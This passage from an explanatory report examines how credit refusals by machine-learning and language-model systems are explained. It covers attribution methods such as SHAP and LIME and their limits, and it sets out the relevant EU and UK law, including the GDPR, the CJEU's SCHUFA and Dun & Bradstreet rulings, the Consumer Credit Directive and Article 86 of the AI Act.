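As in the scorecard example, the main reason can change with the baseline, even if everyone in the comparison group passed. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53% of their available credit. Delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed. Revolving credit (mainly card debt) contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average. A baseline of people who share a fault will make that fault look unimportant, even though comparing an applicant with similar people sounds fairer.

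Linked inputs cause a different problem. Utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so switching it while the balance and limit keep their baseline values produces a record that nobody could have. The model's output for such a record means very little. One version of SHAP instead fills in the remaining inputs with values typical of people who share the ones already switched. However, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which this version gave large shares to irrelevant inputs. A lender that used it could end up citing a factor its system never scored, which Regulation B's commentary forbids. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that links between inputs can make attribution methods disagree even about an input that enters the model as a simple linear term.

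Sudjianto and Burakov avoid impossible records by treating balance, limit and utilisation as one block that switches together. This can give a different result from computing separate values and adding them up afterwards. Suppose a lender refuses only when the balance is high, the limit is low and the time in the job is short. Computed separately, each input gets a third, so card debt (balance plus limit) gets two thirds. If balance and limit switch together, card debt and job tenure get half each. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a more general case for groups by proving that ordinary attributions cannot represent even some very simple functions of one set of correlated inputs, and that grouped attributions offer a way around this.

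### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

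The team then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. Two of these were tables: German Credit, with 20 inputs on each of 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS, with seven inputs on criminal defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, and they disagreed at least as much when explaining neural networks as when explaining logistic regression. The team also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 68% of answers, the participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how to resolve a disagreement, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

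Later work has partly explained these results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many reported disagreements aren't contradictions, because the methods compute different quantities. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and treat missing inputs alike, then measuring their approximation errors, before calling a disagreement real. LIME's zeros and SHAP's halves in the two-input example, for instance, are both correct, because LIME describes small changes to the applicant's record while SHAP describes the distance from the baseline. The lender still has to decide which of these to put on a notice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead describes training models so that different methods would agree more often. That would spare a lender some of these choices, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

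Models can also reach the same decision by relying on different inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of cases, the two models did not share the same three most important inputs, and in 8% they had none of the three in common. So two lenders could refuse the same person, give different reasons and both be telling the truth. The applicant could not tell this apart from an error in one lender's attribution method.

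Lenders have no simple way to test which method is most faithful. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found that no method was best under all conditions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these tests, comprehensiveness, removes the inputs an explanation names and measures how far the model's score falls. Another, sufficiency, keeps only those inputs and checks whether the score stays about the same.

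Suppose an applicant has two problems and the explanation names only one, utilisation. If the lender refuses only when both problems are present, removing utilisation reverses the refusal, so the explanation passes the comprehensiveness test. Keeping only utilisation also leads to approval, so it fails the sufficiency test. If either problem is enough for a refusal, the explanation fails the comprehensiveness test and passes the sufficiency test. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the setting. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons with Baseline Shapley, and found that the form and purpose of the notice supported some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

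### What a share implies about changes

An applicant who reads "card utilisation" on a notice will probably conclude that lower utilisation would have helped. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions do not, in general, support this kind of conclusion. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. A method is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on that input's own effect.

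Suppose someone uses only the attribution to judge whether the output rises or falls as an input increases near the applicant's value. Call the worst-case probability of recognising a falling output the sensitivity, and the worst-case probability of recognising a rising one the specificity. If the family of possible models is flexible enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size, then

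specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no use of the attribution can guarantee, say, 0.6 for both. The proof shows that for any share and any behaviour near the applicant, some model combines the two. The share depends partly on how the model behaves far from the applicant, towards the baseline, so changing the model there can give the share any value without affecting the model's behaviour near the applicant.

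A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice, so the team also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all experiments. On the tabular datasets, LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better. The team's alternative was to change the input and rerun the model many times. In one example, about 20,000 runs were enough to check ten inputs with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%.

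Lenders can partly avoid this problem by constraining a credit model so that higher utilisation never lowers the predicted risk. They then know the direction of the effect without attribution. The theorem also concerns a different question from the one in Regulation B, whose two official methods compare the applicant with an average. A complete attribution method extends that comparison to models that are not additive. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to reading a notice as advice, but a weaker one to using attribution to choose the principal reasons.

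### Good enough for four reasons?

The best evidence that attribution can do this more limited job comes from a study by Blattner and colleagues with FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation. They took 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above a 10% cut-off from credit bureau data. Five companies that sell explanation tools named the four inputs that drove each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools.

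One test was to find other applicants with nearly the same values on those four inputs. If the four inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse them too. A second test was to improve the four inputs and count how many applicants the model then approved.

| How the tool chose the four inputs | Neighbours approved, complex models | Approved after changes, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Approved after changes, logistic regression |
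|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful SHAP values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On complex models, SHAP did far better than random choice, and LIME did barely better than random. Tools that ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values, regardless of whether the inputs helped or hurt the applicant, did worse on these models, presumably because some of the inputs they listed had counted in the applicant's favour.

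Approval rates were low after changes, which confirms that these lists are poor advice. In a separate exercise, the companies proposed changes meant to help each applicant qualify within a year. The proposals for one boosted-tree model contained 62 changes on average, and the model still approved only 36% of the applicants.

FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) sums up the findings as "cautious optimism", and attribution has a reasonable defence along these lines. The notice does not state the shares, so an error of a few points matters only if it changes which groups are on the list. Inputs that a method confuses with one another often belong under the same reason code. For complex models, two tools that both used the most harmful SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, or about 2.3 when the researchers grouped inputs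 by description. The law has never required a unique answer either, since its own two methods can produce different reasons.

The defence works best when the model has named inputs, each constrained to move the score in one direction, and when the last reason on the list ranks well ahead of the next candidate. It is less convincing when it relies on grouping. When the researchers grouped inputs only by type of loan, the overlap rose to 3.1 out of four, but with only four types, a good deal of overlap was inevitable. Broader groups also tell the applicant less. One method may pick out a mortgage payment 30 days late and another a payment 90 days late, and both would be reported as "mortgage delinquency", but someone checking for an error would want to know which payment it was.

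The tests also did not cover the notice itself, because the credit bureau had masked the names of some inputs and nobody could map the results to reason codes. No one knew the true drivers of each refusal, so the study could compare the tools with one another and with chance, but not with the right answer.

### Whether the refusal was wrong

A faithful list of reasons may still be of little use to an applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that popular explanation methods don't provide the evidence that should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision.

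Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chance of approval. That looks absurd, and the researchers assume for the sake of argument that it is. If LIME fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate of risk must then be off for some record near the applicant's. But the estimate for the applicant and the refusal may both be right. The researchers prove similar limits for counterfactual explanations and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient for a decision. Both can show that the decision on some nearby record is wrong, but not that the applicant's is. The theorems do not cover Shapley values, though the researchers dismiss one variant in a footnote because it relies on records far from the applicant's.

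They name three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal. The lender's data may be wrong, and correcting them may lead to approval. The applicant may have relevant information that the model never received. Or equally good models may produce different decisions in the case. Suppose a lender denies a loan, then repeats its development process with different arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start training, and 30 of the 100 resulting models would approve the loan. If the data are accurate and the lender has no reason to prefer the model it used, the researchers estimate a probability of at least 30% that the denial was wrong given those data. A US adverse action notice doesn't have to include any of this evidence.

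*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a lower standard, under which evidence is good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error, because the aim is to trigger a review. An attribution could sometimes meet that standard. An applicant who learns that the model favours larger loan requests has not shown that their own refusal was wrong, but has a sensible reason to ask someone to review the file.

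## The logic of an automated decision under European data protection and consumer credit law

A US lender must give applicants reasons whenever it refuses credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than lending, including jobs and public benefits, but it requires an explanation only when the decision is automated. An applicant refused a loan by software has a right to an explanation under the GDPR, while an applicant refused by a credit officer on the same facts does not. Bringas Colmenarejo, in *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information*, asks why automated decisions should carry obligations that equivalent human ones escape. The EU's Court of Justice points to the particular risks of profiling people automatically, such as errors and discrimination. The distinction gives companies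 a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process and claim that the person decided.

### The text of the regulation

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, relies on the contract or on consent, it must offer safeguards that at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article also bars decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, except with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

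Recital 71 includes "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have, but Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but do not create rights on their own.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR are binding but vaguer. They require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and about the decision's significance and envisaged consequences. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data from elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. The GDPR has no equivalent of the adverse action notice, so a refused applicant who wants to know about their own case has to make a request.

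### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2017), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, argued that the GDPR would in effect create such a right. They supposed that an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, including which inputs matter most. The debate therefore included an idea close to feature attribution from the start.

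In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied that the GDPR required only an explanation of how a system works in general, not an explanation of an individual decision. The legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in a recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 repeats their wording, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to future effects. On this reading, our loan applicant could learn that the lender considers card utilisation and time in the job, but not that the application failed because of utilisation.

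Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought this too narrow. They argued that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it, and that a refused applicant needs enough of it to exercise their other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated, since somebody who knows exactly how a model works and what data it received can work out why it produced a given result. This argument is good for a scorecard but weaker for a language model that draws its verdict at random, because full knowledge of the network and the applicant's file would yield only the probability of a refusal.

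Edwards and Veale (2017) argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that even if a right to an explanation existed, it might not do much good, because most people lack both the time and the expertise to use explanations. They also warned that the law risked giving people transparency instead of a remedy. They were more hopeful about explanations of one person's case than about descriptions of whole models, but they put at least as much weight on duties that do not depend on individuals complaining, such as assessing a system's impact before using it.

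### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on the scope of Article 22 and the content of an explanation. It ruled on scope first, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

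If SCHUFA was right, it owed OQ no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU treated this as a gap in protection and a way of circumventing Article 22.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected applicants. The score was therefore itself an automated decision under Article 22. The judges described the article as a prohibition in principle, so unless an exception applies, a company has to comply even if no applicant invokes it.

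According to a comment on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, a factual finding decided the case. The score counted as a decision because of how banks used it. The same score would presumably not count as a decision if lenders treated it as one factor among several.

### When staff follow a language model

Suppose a language model reads the applicant's file and writes "refuse: high utilisation, unstable employment", and a credit officer signs. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the recommendation is itself a decision if credit officers draw strongly on it, because it is automated and concerns a particular person.

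The lender's records would give some indication of how independently its officers decide. Suppose the model recommends 1,000 refusals and 1,000 approvals, and officers follow 970 of the refusals but only 800 of the approvals. The CJEU looked at what followed an insufficient score, so the relevant figure is the 97% of negative recommendations that end in refusal. The overall agreement rate of 88.5% would make the officers look more independent. The judgment sets no percentage, but 97% would be hard to distinguish from "almost all cases".

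Officers who agree with a recommendation do not necessarily rely on it, since they might refuse nearly all the same people after reading every file closely without one. A lender could test this by giving some officers the files alone. If they refused 960 of a comparable 1,000 applicants, the recommendation would have changed little, but if they refused 700, it would be determining the outcome in many cases. The GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles, so the lender would be prudent to run the test before a regulator asks.

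SCHUFA involved three parties, and the CJEU was concerned that the company with the information was not the one that had granted or refused the loan. A lender that runs its own model has both roles, so that gap does not arise. The concern about circumvention still applies, because the lender could avoid Article 22 if adding an employee's signature were enough to take a decision outside it. European data protection authorities had already reached much the same view in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, which treat a decision as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result.

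The three-party problem can also arise when a lender buys the model from a software company. Unlike SCHUFA, a supplier that only processes files on the lender's instructions is generally not a controller, so the duty to explain stays with the lender. The lender may know as little about the model as OQ's bank knew about her score.

### Dun & Bradstreet: what the explanation must contain

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed a very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

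An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision because it thought the agency had provided enough. CK sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert to specify what the agency had to disclose, and the expert drew up a demanding list:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
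- the value CK received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's account against other cases.

The CJEU did not adopt the list, but held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. It must let the person understand which of their data the system used, and it is required however complex the system is. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

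The court reached this reading partly through the purpose of Article 15. People cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so the information they receive has to be good enough for them to do so. The judgment therefore refers to "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. This largely settles the old dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles, but it does much less to answer Edwards and Veale. Few people would litigate over a phone contract for as long as CK did. The Luxembourg ruling came more than five years after the Austrian decision in CK's favour, and it sent the case back to Vienna.

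The word "actually" also means that the explanation must be faithful, a requirement EU law shares with Regulation B. The judges told the agency to explain how the real assessment came about if it differed from the "equal weighting" version sent to CK.

However, the European applicant can find out more about mistakes. The GDPR separately entitles applicants to obtain their personal data, and the judgment confirms that this is the way to check its accuracy. The applicant would be able to see a clerk's typing error, which a US notice might not show.

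### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A controller that thinks an explanation would disclose a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see.

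SCHUFA's answer to OQ would therefore no longer end the matter, although applicants may still have to trust an official's reading of a document that they never see themselves. The procedure also does not give CK the comparison scores that the expert had wanted her to have.

When a lender uses a language model, a dispute over secrecy seems more likely to concern the lender's written instructions to the model than the billions of numbers inside the network. The lender often does not have those numbers, and since the judges thought even a formula too complicated to be useful, nobody is likely to insist on sending them to a loan applicant. The instructions are readable, short enough for an authority to read in an afternoon, and perhaps the nearest thing to "principles" that the lender has. The lender may want to hide them from competitors, or from applicants who would tailor their letters to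 match.

### The lower threshold for consumer credit

Consumers applying for credit have a further right under Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023), even if a human made the final decision. It applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives November 20, 2026 as the implementation date. A directive works through national laws, so the exact procedure can differ between countries.

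The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which consists of a clear and comprehensible explanation, a chance to put their own view and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation has to cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Muller, in a presentation for the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes this as an extension of scope compared with the GDPR. The difference matters most when a language model assists an officer:

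| Role of the language model | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 18(8) of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts data for a scorer, and an officer makes a genuine decision | Probably does not apply | Applies |
| Recommends, and the officer weighs it with other evidence | Probably does not apply | Applies |
| Recommends refusal, and the officer almost always agrees | Probably applies, after SCHUFA | Applies |
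| Decides alone | Applies | Applies |

If the officer assesses the applicant without any automated processing and uses the model only to draft the letter, neither right should arise.

Because the directive makes the explanation part of human intervention, a lender probably can't meet the requirement with a chatbot's reply. Somebody at the lender has to explain the assessment, which they can do only if they have found out how it was made. The consumer also has a right to a review, but the lender can still refuse the loan afterwards.

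The directive also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants without delay that the assessment was automated, that they can have a human assess them, and how to contest the decision. This first message need not include reasons, so applicants must ask for an explanation. American applicants receive reasons, but Regulation B gives them no right to have the decision reconsidered.

For an applicant who has written a letter, another rule in the directive may matter more: lenders may not base the assessment on sensitive data, including health data. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2021), recommended an explicit ban while the directive was still a draft. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule makes no exception for consent. If a lender gave a language model the whole letter, the input would include the applicant's account of the illness behind the gap in work. If that account contributed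 to the refusal, a faithful explanation would reveal that the lender had broken the rule. A lender would do better to remove such passages first, though the remaining text might still hint at the illness.

### Pending changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed a looser version of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The draft rewrote the prohibition as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It also allowed a decision to count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

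The member states have resisted the first of these changes. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, an early Council draft appeared to drop the restructuring of the article. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions and addresses the contract point in a recital. The compromise would not require automated processing to be the only possible way to make the decision.

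The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on October 21. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that the Parliament's position was due in February 2027. In December, however, *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament's negotiations had paused because of a split in its largest group. Article 22 therefore still applies in the form the CJEU interpreted.

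If the April wording is kept, lenders will find it easier to justify letting a model decide alone, but they will still owe the applicant the safeguards and the explanation. The April note also refers to a clarification that controllers may treat requests made with abusive intent as excessive. That could affect explanations more directly, because applicants must request them, and lenders may be tempted to treat a request as abusive if it looks like preparation for a lawsuit.

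The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has already relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit significant automated decisions but set tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. The organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. British courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but do not have to follow it.

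### How far the law assumes feature attribution

None of these texts requires Shapley values or any other attribution method. Recital 56 of the EU's directive comes closest. Under it, the explanation should include "the main variables, the logic and risks involved", and attribution methods rank the main variables. But the phrase is missing from Article 18(8) itself, so lawyers could have almost the same argument about Recital 56 as they had about Recital 71.

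The European data protection authorities' guidelines, which the CJEU quotes, advise controllers to find simple ways to describe the rationale behind a decision or "the criteria relied on". In their example of a credit refusal, the lender lists the main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it is relevant, but not how much each characteristic contributed to the decision. *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), which the UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, goes further and describes both LIME and SHAP among the tools an organisation might use.

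An attribution list would supply only part of what the CJEU asked for in Dun & Bradstreet. Suppose the lender gives our applicant a ranked list with card utilisation first and time in the job second. The applicant now knows which data mattered most, but not how the lender used them or what would have changed the result. The FinRegLab tests showed that attribution is a poor guide to what would have changed the result, so a lender that wants to follow the court's suggestion and explain this has to rerun the model on altered data.

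A list of four US-style reasons alone would therefore probably give too little information to satisfy Article 15. A usable answer might name the data used, explain that the model compares applicants with past borrowers, identify high utilisation as the main problem, and say that the lender would have approved the loan if utilisation had been below 50% and everything else unchanged. Attribution can help to identify the main problem.

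For *The Explanation Dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts the output of explanation methods in a questionnaire built around a credit case, then interviewed them about what the GDPR requires. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they lacked information. They also raised the conflict of interest between a controller, which chooses what to present, and the person who may want to use it against the controller. The study was small and qualitative and covered particular explanations, so better presentation might have met some of the complaints, but it would not have removed the conflict of interest.

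Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), a team of lawyers and computer scientists that included Huber, started from the law instead. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* derives requirements for explanation methods from the GDPR, the duties of company directors, and product safety and liability law. Each field required different properties, and existing methods did not fully meet the requirements. A more readable notice would not fix the main shortcomings, which were in correctness (whether the explanation matches the model) and in estimates of how confident one can be in it.

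The deeper assumption in all these texts is that the input already consists of distinct factors. "Variables", "criteria" and "which of his or her personal data" fit a system like Dun & Bradstreet's, where each factor has a name, a value and an interval. Our applicant's letter has no such factors until somebody decides what to count as one, whether the illness, the length of the gap, the tone or a single ambiguous sentence.

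A lender using a language model could still describe the procedure quite easily by listing the documents the model read, summarising its instructions and explaining what the officer did next. The principles are harder to describe. An instruction to give weight to stable employment shows what the lender wanted the model to do, much as "equal weighting" described what Dun & Bradstreet claimed to have done. CK was entitled to know what had actually happened to her data, and a lender can't establish that for a language model by reading the instructions it gave.

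## Explaining the role of AI in a decision: the EU AI Act and US state laws

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that takes effect in stages, gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used an AI system in deciding about them (Article 86). Other articles require suppliers of AI systems to give information to that organisation. For example, a lender might turn to its supplier if it cannot tell from its own instructions why a language model recommended refusing an applicant.

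The Act calls the organisation that uses a system the deployer. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A bank that buys a finished underwriting tool is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own is also the provider.

### Who can ask, and about which decisions

Article 86 protects "any affected person", but it is unclear whether that includes companies. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Austrian ministry responsible for consumer protection, advises deployers to assume that it does, since a one-person company refused a loan is in much the same position as a self-employed person. The question would rarely matter for credit, though, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers only the creditworthiness of natural persons.

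That list, Annex III, covers credit scoring as well as systems that select job applicants or assess claims for public benefits. Article 86 applies to every system on the list except those for critical infrastructure. A provider can exempt a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. Assessing somebody's finances to predict whether they will repay is profiling almost by definition, so few credit tools could qualify for this exemption.

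*AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) summarises the draft guidelines on high-risk classification that the European Commission published in 2026. Under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's status, and several systems whose joint outputs influence one decision count as a single system. A language model that extracts the length of an employment gap for a separate credit scorer would therefore be part of a high-risk system. A model that only drafts the letter after a refusal probably would not be, because it does not influence the decision.

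The deployer must have taken the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, and some commentators conclude that a system that only helps prepare a decision falls outside the article. Hospes and colleagues disagree, because a recital cannot override the article it introduces. They consider a significant influence sufficient, even if a person made the final decision. On that reading, a credit officer who reads "refuse: high utilisation, unstable employment" and weighs it against the rest of the file would owe the applicant an explanation, even though Article 22 of the GDPR probably would not apply.

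The person affected can demand an explanation from the deployer, but this rule is hard to apply when one company runs the system and another makes the decision. Hospes and colleagues think that if a phone company uses a credit agency's score to refuse a customer a contract, the customer can probably demand the explanation from the agency. This would fit the SCHUFA ruling, in which the court counted the score itself as a decision.

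Finally, the decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Parliament's draft also mentioned "socio-economic well-being", but the final text leaves it out, and commentators disagree about whether a purely financial loss is enough. An applicant refused because of an illness has a much easier argument, since discrimination concerns fundamental rights, but they may need the explanation to find out that the illness mattered. The words "they consider" help such an applicant because they make the applicant's own view of the harm relevant.

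### The role of the system and the main elements of the decision

The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things, the first of which is the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure. According to Hospes and colleagues, this includes the stage at which the deployer used the system, what it was for, how much of the decision it determined, and how far a person could and did change the result.

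The lender might tell our loan applicant, "A language model read your application and your letter and recommended refusal. A credit officer read the recommendation and a two-line summary, but not your letter, and agreed." The lender can write this from its own records without knowing how the model works internally. The explanation is also useful to the applicant, who now knows that no person has read the letter.

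The second requirement, to explain "the main elements of the decision taken", is harder. The Parliament's draft required the "main parameters" of the decision and the related input data. The final text replaced "parameters" with "elements" and dropped the reference to input data. Hospes and colleagues argue that the deployer must still disclose this data, because under Recital 171 the explanation should help people exercise their rights, and they can hardly do so without knowing what information about them the system received.

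It is disputed whether the deployer must also disclose how much weight each factor carried. They report that Hacker, a legal scholar, doubts that Article 86 generally requires disclosing which parts of the input were most influential, but accepts that it does when those parts are among the main elements of the decision. They would include the weighting in the explanation because it can reveal discrimination.

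The difference may be smaller than it looks. On Hacker's view, the lender could perhaps list card utilisation, time in the job and the applicant's letter without ranking them. But to decide that these were main elements and the applicant's income was not, it would still need some idea of what affected the outcome. Article 86 does not mention feature attribution, but a deployer needs it, or some substitute, to compile even an unranked list.

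Article 86 refers to elements of the decision rather than of the model's output, so if the credit officer had a separate reason for refusing, such as a doubtful payslip, the explanation should include it. The article sets no deadline, form or fee. Hospes and colleagues recommend following the GDPR, under which the answer is free and normally due within a month. Article 86 also gives the applicant no right to correct the data or have the decision reviewed, so they would have to look for those rights elsewhere.

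### Where other EU law comes first

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, which leaves it with an odd selection of cases. The GDPR already requires an explanation of solely automated decisions, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling confirmed. The Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans assessed with automated processing, but generally not mortgages or loans above €100,000. EU or national law can also create exceptions to Article 86.

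| Decision | Explanation already due under other EU law? | Left for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan, officer weighs the model's recommendation | Yes, under the directive | Little |
| Mortgage, officer weighs the recommendation | Probably not | Nearly everything |
| Job application, software rejects it alone | Yes, under the GDPR | Little |
| Job application, recruiter weighs a ranking | Probably not | Nearly everything |
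| Benefit claim, official weighs an assessment | Probably not | Nearly everything |

Our applicant's personal loan is therefore one of the cases where the new right adds least. If the same person sent the same letter with a job application, and a recruiter rejected them after reading a language model's summary, Article 86 might be the only EU provision entitling them to an explanation. In the benefits case, national law may require an authority to give reasons, but Article 86 would still apply, because only rights under EU law can displace it.

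It is unsettled how completely Article 86 gives way. The words "to the extent" suggest that Article 86 could still fill a gap, for example if a GDPR explanation covered the model's logic but left out what the credit officer did.

### What the supplier must tell the deployer

Under Article 13, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and must help deployers interpret that output.

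For a conventional credit scorer, such instructions could list the input features, state which way each one can move the score, and describe the attribution method and its baseline. A bank could use this information to answer most applicants. For a language model, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide explanatory information only "where applicable", so if the system has no such ability, the provider has none to describe. The system might still fall short of the general transparency requirement, but Article 13 doesn't specify how well a deployer must be able to interpret an output.

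The Parliament's draft expressly linked the explanation owed to the applicant with Article 13. The final text does not, but Hospes and colleagues point out that the two remain connected in practice, because a deployer cannot explain a system it cannot interpret.

The maker of the underlying language model has separate duties. The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different systems. Under Article 53 and Annex XII, the maker of such a model must give documentation to companies that want to build on it. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum length of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for these models took effect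 on August 2, 2025, but models already on the market have two more years to comply.

All of this describes the model in general. The documentation would be the same whether the bank refused an applicant because of card debt or because of an illness, or a company used the model to write advertisements.

### A bank that builds on a commercial model

Suppose a bank writes its own prompt for a commercial language model, connects the model to its loan files and uses it to assess applicants. The bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, as well as its deployer, because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. It must then produce the instructions for use that Article 13 requires itself.

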